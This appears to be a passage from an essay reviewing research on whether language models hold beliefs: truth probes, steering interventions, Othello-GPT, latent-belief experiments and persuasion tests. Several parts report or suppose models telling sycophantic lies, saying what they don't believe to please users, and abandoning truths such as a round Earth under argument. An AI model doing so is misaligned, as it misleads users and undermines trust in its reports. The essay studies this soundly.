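If $t_P$ is longer than $t_G$, the dot product of the truth directions for affirmative and negated sentences is negative, and the probe labels negated sentences backwards. If the two are equally long, the truth directions are at right angles and the probe performs at chance on negated sentences. If $t_G$ is longer, the probe transfers to negated sentences. A probe built to use both $t_G$ and $t_P$ classified simple statements with 94% accuracy. Bürger could not rule out that $t_G$ is itself a mixture of other features.

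*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) tracks both directions across the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B. At layer 7, $t_P$ explained about 38% of the variation related to truth and $t_G$ about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues studied, each explained about 33%. By the middle layers, $t_G$ was dominant. Probes trained on plain sentences behaved as the formula predicts: their AUROC on negated sentences was close to 0 between layers 4 and 10, and they transferred well in the middle layers. The two-dimensional structure therefore seems to be a temporary stage in the model's processing of a sentence.

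This can't be the whole explanation for the failures on LLaMA 30b, because those probes used late layers. Bao and colleagues attribute such failures to the model. When they trained probes on plain sentences and tested them on negated ones, the probes failed on all six topics in Llama-2-7B, but succeeded on four in Llama-3.1-8B and all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. More capable models seem to encode truth more consistently. But the study used only one layer per model, and for Llama-3.1-8B it was layer 12, where Poulis and colleagues later found the two directions evenly matched. Probes a few layers deeper might have done better.

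Negation was one of the easier problems. Poulis and colleagues also used sentences that require counting, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." A probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUROC of only 0.57 on lists of five, while one trained on lists of five reached 0.82. Putting "Is the following correct?" before a simple fact turned the truth direction almost at right angles to the original one. In *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025) found that probes transferred well between short conversations that ended in a lie but poorly to longer ones.

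Training a model to be a chatbot can also make its representation of truth less uniform. Ying and colleagues found that probes trained on ordinary kinds of truth detected sycophantic lies with an AUROC of 0.74 in the original version of Llama 70B and 0.62 in the chatbot version.

Mendozza and Søgaard found that training on diverse data produced truth directions that were consistent across subjects. This is good evidence that such directions exist, but weaker evidence that they extend to subjects left out of the training data, which is the benefit researchers want from uniformity.

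These results make it hard to say whether uniformity is a fact about models or about researchers' tools, because the same model can look uniform or not depending on the layer and the training sentences. Herrmann and Levinstein accept this. They say that the condition always requires a method that works across many subjects, but that what satisfies it depends on the methods available. If truth appears at later layers for more complicated sentences, and researchers learn to predict which layer to use, then a probe that moves between layers could still show high uniformity. They also grant that a model might track truth in a piecemeal way that nobody can decode systematically, in which case it would have beliefs in some sense but no single belief-like representation.

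This is consistent for a standard meant to be useful to interpreters, but it has the awkward result that a model could gain a belief-like representation because someone published a better probe, even though nothing in the model had changed. It is more natural to say that the model had the representation all along and researchers have now found it. A more elaborate decoder might also learn to tell true from false itself, instead of detecting a distinction the model already represents. Bao and colleagues tested for this by replacing the weights of Llama-3.1-8B with random numbers. Their probes' AUROC on sentences about animals fell from 1.0 to between 0.50 and 0.58, so these simple probes could not have created the truth direction themselves. Any more flexible decoder should have to pass the same test.

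### Use

The use condition requires the model to draw on the state, in the way that suits a belief, when it produces its output. This condition comes from the ordinary idea that beliefs guide action, and it rules out states that a probe can read but the model does not use. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) reports such a case in OLMo-2-1B, a small model given symbols generated by a process with hidden states. A probe could recover an ideal observer's credences about those states, but interventions on the activations failed entirely, even when the researchers replaced the whole activation.

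Marks and Tegmark tested for use by trying to make a model treat false statements as true. They showed it examples of statements about Spanish vocabulary labelled "TRUE" or "FALSE", followed by a new statement for it to label. While the model processed the new statement, they added a truth direction to its activations, scaled so that it would turn the average false statement into the average true one as far as the probe could tell. They then measured how far the model's answer moved. If $D$ is the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE", the effect on false statements is

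$$\frac{D_{\text{false, edited}} - D_{\text{false}}}{D_{\text{true}} - D_{\text{false}}}.$$

An effect of 0 means that the edit did nothing, and an effect of 1 means that the model labelled false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it labelled real truths. They also ran the test in the other direction, subtracting the truth direction from true statements. In LLaMA-2-13B the results depended heavily on how they had found the direction:

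| Training sentences | How they found the direction | False to true | True to false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities, plain and negated | Difference of averages | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Cities, plain and negated | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Cities, plain and negated | CCS | 0.31 | 0.73 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference of averages | 0.70 | 0.54 |

The difference of averages is the average activation for true sentences minus the average for false ones. Logistic regression is the usual way to train a simple probe on labelled data. The three methods classified the Spanish sentences about equally well, so accuracy did not show which direction the model used.

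The last row shows that a successful intervention doesn't prove that a direction encodes truth. Marks and Tegmark derived the direction in that row from text unrelated to facts, which ended in either a likely or an unlikely word, and intervening with it still had a large effect. They think this may be because true statements about Spanish vocabulary are nearly always likely too. Accuracy helps distinguish truth from likelihood, because probes trained on likelihood did worse than chance on sentences where the two differ. After "The city of Paris is not in", for example, LLaMA-2-70B rates "France" as the most probable country, which would make the sentence false.

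Labelling statements is also a small part of what beliefs do. Herrmann and Levinstein contrast belief with grammatical number. After the word "People", a model should predict "are", and if researchers edit the activation from plural to singular, it should predict "is". With belief, the right prediction depends on the model's other internal states. A model that aims to tell the truth and a model that aims to deceive will both do better with true beliefs, but they will give opposite outputs. Researchers don't know enough about how models combine their internal states to say in general how changing one belief should affect the output.

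One partial answer is to test whether a change spreads to related sentences. Schouten and colleagues moved the activation for a premise along the truth direction and checked whether the activation for the conclusion moved along it too. Their results suggest that the direction helps carry information from premise to conclusion. This is closer to what a belief does than labelling is, although the test measured a change inside the model, not in its answers. Mendozza and Søgaard found that pushing activations along their probes' directions reliably changed the models' downstream behavior.

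These successes are evidence of belief only if the same state also meets the other conditions. In Llama 3.3 70B, it may not meet them all, since the general truth direction did not steer the model towards correct answers.

Herrmann and Levinstein compare their conditions with three that Jacqueline Harding proposed in 2023 for deciding when a model represents a grammatical property. Harding requires that the activations carry information about the property, that the model use them for its task, and that they could in principle misrepresent it. The first two correspond to accuracy and use. Herrmann and Levinstein think the third adds nothing for belief, because a state that marks sentences as true or false can always mark one wrongly, and the interventions that test for use already switch the marks. Harding has no conditions that correspond to coherence or uniformity. A model can represent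 that "People" is plural without representing anything about other words, but it's hard to see how it could take a sentence to be true without treating the sentence's negation as false.

### Beliefs that last

All four conditions describe a model at a single moment. People's beliefs also persist from day to day and change in fairly predictable ways when they learn something. Under the standard rule, conditionalization, someone who learns only $E$ should change her credence in $H$ to $P(H \mid E)$, the credence she already had in $H$ on the assumption that $E$ is true. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether models must meet any such condition. Philosophers disagree more about rules for changing beliefs than about rules for holding them at one time, and in 2024 researchers had no developed way to compare a model's beliefs at different times. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest that some stability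 within a conversation might be a reasonable requirement. It is less clear how stable beliefs should be during training, which changes the model's weights.

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that deciding whether a state is a belief requires distinguishing belief from what philosophers call acceptance, which means treating a claim as settled for some practical purpose. A defence lawyer may accept during a trial that her client is innocent without believing it. What she accepts is fairly coherent, covers many subjects and guides what she says, so it could meet much of the four-part standard. But her acceptance depends on what is at stake and ends with the trial, whereas a belief should stay the same across contexts and respond to evidence. Friedman and Duede think that current probes are too coarse to detect this difference.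 Probes might also miss beliefs that are fragmented, so that different situations bring out different ones. Researchers could try reading a probe while varying the stakes and the evidence separately, but they would first have to work out which changes in a model's situation count as raising the stakes.

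## Stable action and the behavioural test for belief

A belief should affect what its holder does across many situations. Goldstein and Levinstein therefore split the question of whether a chatbot has beliefs and desires into two parts. They ask whether it has internal states that represent the world and whether it has stable dispositions to act. They find strong evidence of representation but inconclusive evidence about stable dispositions to act.

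### Representation in Othello-GPT

Their main example is Othello-GPT, a small transformer that Li, Hopkins and colleagues built for *Emergent World Representations* (2022). In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white pieces on an 8×8 board, and a player who traps a line of the opponent's pieces flips them to their own colour. The researchers trained the network on lists of moves such as "F5 D6 C3", without giving it the rules or showing it a board. It learned to make legal moves more than 99% of the time, according to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025).

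Goldstein and Levinstein take five conditions on representation from different philosophical theories and argue that language models meet all of them. The first is that an internal state must carry information about what it represents, as smoke carries information about fire. Li's probes predicted from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%, compared with 26.2% on an untrained copy of the network.

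The state must also affect what the model does. If the activations merely stored the list of moves, a probe that had learned the rules of Othello during training might have worked out the board itself. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that Li's probes were nonlinear, which makes this worry harder to dismiss. But Li and colleagues also edited the activations to encode a different board, for example with one piece flipped, and the network then predicted moves that were legal on the edited board. This worked even for boards that no legal game could produce.

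Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg weakened the worry further in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023). They found that linear probes work if they classify pieces as "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. A black piece is "mine" on black's turns and "yours" on white's, so the feature that a linear probe for "black" must detect reverses with every move. Adding the right vector to the activations was enough to change the network's moves. *MetaOthello* (2026) repeated such edits in networks trained on more than one version of the rules, and a probe for boards under one version could also be used to steer the network's moves under another.

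A third condition requires internal states to interact in ways that resemble ordinary reasoning. Othello-GPT seems to update its record of the board and then use it to find legal moves, much as a person would. However, Goldstein and Levinstein cite work by Lin and colleagues suggesting that the model finds those moves using thousands of narrow rules instead of a few general ones. Goldstein and Levinstein also concede that the rules of Othello work like a grammar, permitting some moves and forbidding others, so tracking the board does not amount to understanding physical cause and effect.

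Structural theories add that relations among the internal states should mirror relations among the things they represent. Othello-GPT has internal directions for each square, but this alone doesn't show that it represents which squares are neighbours. Goldstein and Levinstein cite evidence of this kind of structure in GPT-3. After seeing examples of "north" and "east" on a grid of numbers, the model could also identify south and west, which suggests that it had related the four compass directions to each other before seeing the grid.

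Finally, some selective process must explain why the state carries its information. Toads have perceptual states that respond to small, dark, moving objects, and evolution kept these states because they helped toads catch flies. Training similarly keeps whatever reduces a network's prediction errors, as a record of the board does for Othello-GPT. Unlike mutations, adjustments during training are not random, but Goldstein and Levinstein see no reason why this should matter for representation.

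Othello-GPT also helps answer the objection that language models only memorise answers. Every game starts with one of four moves, which divide the possible games into four quadrants. Li and colleagues trained a network on games from three quadrants and found that it did equally well in the fourth. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) observes that this rules out simple recall of continuations seen in training. The result doesn't rule out the thousands of narrow rules, which could also apply in the fourth quadrant.

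Othello-GPT learned to predict legal moves, whether good or bad. Supposing that it wants to win does not help explain anything it does. It may represent the board without having beliefs about it in the full sense, because a full belief guides its holder towards something the holder wants.

### The problem of instability

Small changes to a prompt can change a model's behaviour a great deal, and Goldstein and Levinstein call this instability "potentially the most serious threat" to the view that models have beliefs and desires. They give less weight to the objection that a chatbot can't act because it only produces text. They reply that some language models control robots, and that a person who could communicate only through text would still have beliefs and desires.

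The threat is serious because attributing a goal to someone means expecting them to pursue it by different means as circumstances change. If a model recommends a plan under one wording of a question and rejects it under another, no single set of beliefs and desires predicts both answers. Representationalists face the same problem, because an internal state that guides behaviour under only one of the wordings doesn't seem to play the role of a belief.

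Goldstein and Levinstein suggest two replies. The first is that each conversation may produce a separate agent, so an agent playing chess wants to win and has no interest in the poem another agent wrote yesterday. The second is that all the conversations may serve one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and the model sometimes says things it doesn't believe in order to achieve it. Both replies need limits. If every change of wording creates a new agent, the first reply fits any behaviour. For the second reply, inconsistent answers are evidence of lying only if there is an independent way to find out what the model believes.

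The 2026 version of Goldstein and Levinstein's paper adds a discussion of coding agents, language models that can edit files, run programs and use other tools. These agents break a large task into smaller ones, write code, test it and try again when the tests fail. It is natural to explain this behaviour by what an agent believes about the code and what it is trying to build. Goldstein and Levinstein still have reservations: users set the agents' goals, each session starts afresh, and the agents' behaviour may come from a patchwork of training and instructions instead of a coherent set of desires.

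The weakest of these reservations seems to be that users set the goals, since an employee can want to finish a task that someone else assigned. The remark about blank slates doesn't hold for all systems in late 2026. ChatGPT has been able to save details between conversations since 2024, and any agent with access to files can leave notes for its next session. Such notes could support a lasting belief if later sessions relied on them and corrected them when they turned out to be wrong. Goldstein and Levinstein don't think forgetting rules out belief, because a model can change its answers in response to evidence within a session, and people forget things too. The worry about a patchwork of desires remains, and it should be tested with the kind of experiment they recommend, in which researchers vary the prompt and check whether the behaviour stays coherent.

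### One number behind sixteen answers

Alex Smolin and Bryan Wilder ran a large experiment of this kind in September 2026 for *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They tested whether a single number for each case, which they call a latent belief, could predict a model's answers to many different questions about that case. They used three kinds of case:

- a patient who may have chronic kidney disease
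- a player in Werewolf, a game in which villagers try to find out who among them is secretly a werewolf
- a social science experiment in which people in one condition may have scored higher on average than people in the other

There were 500 cases of each kind and 16 questions about each case. Three questions asked how likely something was, for example that the patient had the disease. The other thirteen asked for a decision, such as whether to screen the patient. Twelve of these decision questions came in sets of three, which described the same choice as a probability threshold, a bet and a pair of costs.

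Suppose a model's degree of belief that a patient has the disease is 0.4. All three descriptions in the table then recommend acting, and with a belief of 0.3 none of them does:

| Description | Belief of 0.4 | Belief of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Screen if the probability is at least 33.3% | 0.4 is above 0.333: screen | 0.3 is below 0.333: don't screen |
| A bet that wins 2 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 if not | 0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.2: accept | 0.3 × 2 − 0.7 × 1 = −0.1: decline |
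| Missing a case costs 2, an unnecessary screening costs 1 | Not screening costs 0.8 on average, screening 0.6: screen | Not screening costs 0.6, screening 0.7: don't screen |

In general, if the bet wins $r$ points or a miss costs $r$ times as much as a false alarm, acting is better when the belief $p$ satisfies $rp > 1-p$, or

$$p > \frac{1}{r+1}.$$

Smolin and Wilder used values of 2, 4, 9 and 19 for $r$, which give thresholds of 33.3%, 20%, 10% and 5%.

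They then fitted a simple statistical model. If $z$ is the latent belief about a case, the probability that the language model acts in decision $j$ is given by

$$\ln\frac{\Pr(\text{act})}{1-\Pr(\text{act})} = \alpha_j + \beta_j \ln\frac{z}{1-z}, \qquad \beta_j > 0.$$

A higher belief therefore always makes acting more likely, and $\beta_j$ determines how sharply. This restriction matters because a complicated enough formula could encode any set of answers in one number. To test the fit, they took new cases, inferred $z$ from the three likelihood answers alone and used it to predict the thirteen decisions. They also inferred $z$ from the decisions alone and predicted the likelihood answers.

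The researchers measured success by concordance, the share of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order. Guessing would score 0.5. Of the nine models, the most capable scored between about 0.8 and 0.95 across the three domains, and weaker models scored much lower. Giving each case a second latent number didn't improve the predictions. For the best models, the predictions also stayed accurate when the researchers fitted the statistical model without any examples from the domain being predicted, or without any that used the same description of the choice. The probability that these models stated when asked directly was over 90% as useful for prediction as all their other answers together.

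Smolin and Wilder used each model's decisions to work out how high its degree of belief had to be before it acted. The weaker models often needed a higher degree of belief to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision described differently. This difference largely disappeared in the strongest models, and GPT-5.6 Terra came close to the thresholds it was told to use under all three descriptions. This instability across wordings therefore seems to be more a weakness of less capable models than a feature of language models in general, at least for decisions like these.

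Goldstein and Levinstein's premise that behavioural evidence is much more limited for models than for people no longer holds for one-off judgements. Researchers can ask a model 16 questions about each of 1,500 cases without its earlier answers influencing later ones, which would be impossible with a human subject. The premise still partly holds for agents that work on long projects. Every question in the experiment called for a single decision, and Smolin and Wilder leave other kinds of task to future work.

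They acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that the models have beliefs. A medical calculator that estimates the risk of kidney disease and applies whatever threshold a doctor enters would also give consistent decisions across the three descriptions. An interpretationist can answer that the calculator does only one thing, while the same language model also finds werewolves and predicts experiments. But most of the questions also set the model's goal by specifying a threshold, a payoff or a cost. The experiment is therefore good evidence of a stable degree of belief, in the interpretationist's sense, but much less evidence that the model has stable desires of its own.

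### Who the believer is

A belief, if there is one, could belong to the model, meaning one set of weights used in millions of conversations, or to an instance, meaning the model together with the text in one context window. Smolin and Wilder tested how much the difference matters. They had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 each write five separate passages of reasoning about each case, then continued each passage five times by asking for a probability. Across 30 cases, this gave 750 answers for each model in each domain.

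About half the variation in the answers to the same case depended on which passage came before them. For example, one passage might describe a Werewolf player's silence as suspicious, and another might describe it as unimportant. Answers given after one passage still helped predict decisions made after another, but answers given after the same passage usually predicted those decisions better. Some of the belief therefore seems to come from the weights, and some seems to form as an instance reasons. Neither of the two models was among the strongest in the study, so the proportion may differ for those.

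Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, argue that instances are better candidates for minds than whole models, which behave too differently from one conversation to the next. They reject the objection that only the transcript connects the steps of a conversation. In an experiment they cite, researchers gave Claude a line of verse ending in "grab it" and asked for a rhyming second line. A feature for "rabbit" became active before Claude began the second line, and it influenced the words leading up to the rhyme. If a different model took over after "His hunger", it would have the same transcript but might plan to end on "habit" instead. The instance therefore contains something like an intention that the text doesn't record.

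Beckmann and Butlin add two further candidates based on personas, which are stable characters that a model can adopt. One persona is the helpful assistant. Another, which they call Aura after a name suggested by David Chalmers, claims to be conscious and can emerge gradually over a long conversation. On one view, a new mind begins within the instance when Aura replaces the assistant. On the other, a single Aura exists wherever the model adopts that persona. Both views make the believer more consistent, but the first implies that a new mind begins with access to the assistant's earlier internal states, and the second implies that a single mind believes opposite things when two users tell Aura opposite things. Beckmann and Butlin leave all three options open.

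The choice of believer matters for probes because what a model represents as true can change with its persona, as it did in a study by Lampinen and colleagues that Beckmann and Butlin cite. Ordinary role-play has weaker effects. Nearly every instance will agree on a fact such as Paris being in France, so it makes little difference whether we attribute that belief to the model or to the instance. When a conclusion depends on a passage of reasoning, I think it is better to attribute the belief to the instance, because another instance of the same model may have reached the opposite conclusion.

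### Beliefs under pressure

Treating instances as the believers explains why two conversations can end in different answers, but not why a model would abandon an obvious truth within a single conversation. Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, tried to make models abandon five such truths, including that the Earth is round, that evolution is true and that 2 + 2 = 4. A core belief is one on which many others depend, so people usually keep it even when they can't answer an argument against it.

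The researchers offered no evidence against the claims. They appealed to friendship and trust, argued that the model couldn't verify its training data, and used its earlier concessions against it. They counted a model as giving way if it endorsed the false claim or explicitly suspended judgement. All eight models from October 2025 gave way on every claim, usually within three to eight turns. Eight newer models tested in February 2026 often resisted the appeals to friendship but eventually gave way to philosophical arguments. Typically, a model first conceded that its confidence only reflected its training, and later concluded that it couldn't rule out the false claim.

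These results are evidence that the models didn't protect these claims as core beliefs, but they are weak evidence of how fragile the claims were. Sokol and colleagues counted a model as failing if it gave way in any of five runs, and they don't report how often models gave way. They also didn't try the same conversations on people. Some of their prompts demanded that the model state the false claim without caveats, and a person might comply just to end the argument. GPT-4o went on to describe how ships and sunsets would work on a flat Earth, but it could have done that while merely supposing the Earth was flat. A better test would give the model an unrelated task after it had given way, such as planning a flight between Chile and Australia, and check whether it relied on a round or flat Earth.

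### Whether interpretability needs behaviour

Friedman and Duede think questions like this show why researchers should begin with behaviour in varied situations. They draw a parallel with neuroscience research on electric fish, some of which find objects in the dark by sensing distortions in the electric field around them. Researchers who stimulated the whole body of the fish learned how it avoids interference from other fish. They didn't realise that prey produces much more local signals until they watched the fish hunt. By imitating those signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed. Friedman and Duede expect probes to miss things in the same way if researchers don't first know what a model does and when.

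Friedman and Duede recommend varying a model's training, prompts, tools and earlier conversation, and using tests that it would almost certainly fail if it lacked the ability in question. They describe a study in which Geng and colleagues asked models for their views on issues such as banning single-use plastics and observed whether they chose disposable or reusable utensils. After the models debated or read about an issue, both their stated views and their choices shifted. Friedman and Duede point out that this result is useful for safety even if nobody calls the views beliefs.

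A representationalist can accept using behaviour to decide what to look for, but deny that behaviour is enough to establish what researchers have found. When a model says that the Earth is flat, it may have changed its belief or may only be going along with the user, and its words would be the same either way. Goldstein and Levinstein's point about access is relevant here, because researchers can check whether the model's internal representation of the claim changed when its answer did. Othello-GPT also supports this reply. Its legal moves alone couldn't show whether it kept track of the board, but researchers could find out by editing its activations.

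The disagreement is therefore mostly about where to start, and Smolin and Wilder's questions suggest an experiment that would satisfy both sides. Researchers could look for an internal state that matches a model's latent belief about a patient and edit it from 0.4 to 0.25. If that state is the belief that guides the model's decisions, the model should no longer act at the 33.3% threshold, whether the question describes a probability, a bet or a pair of costs. It should still act at 20%, 10% and 5%.
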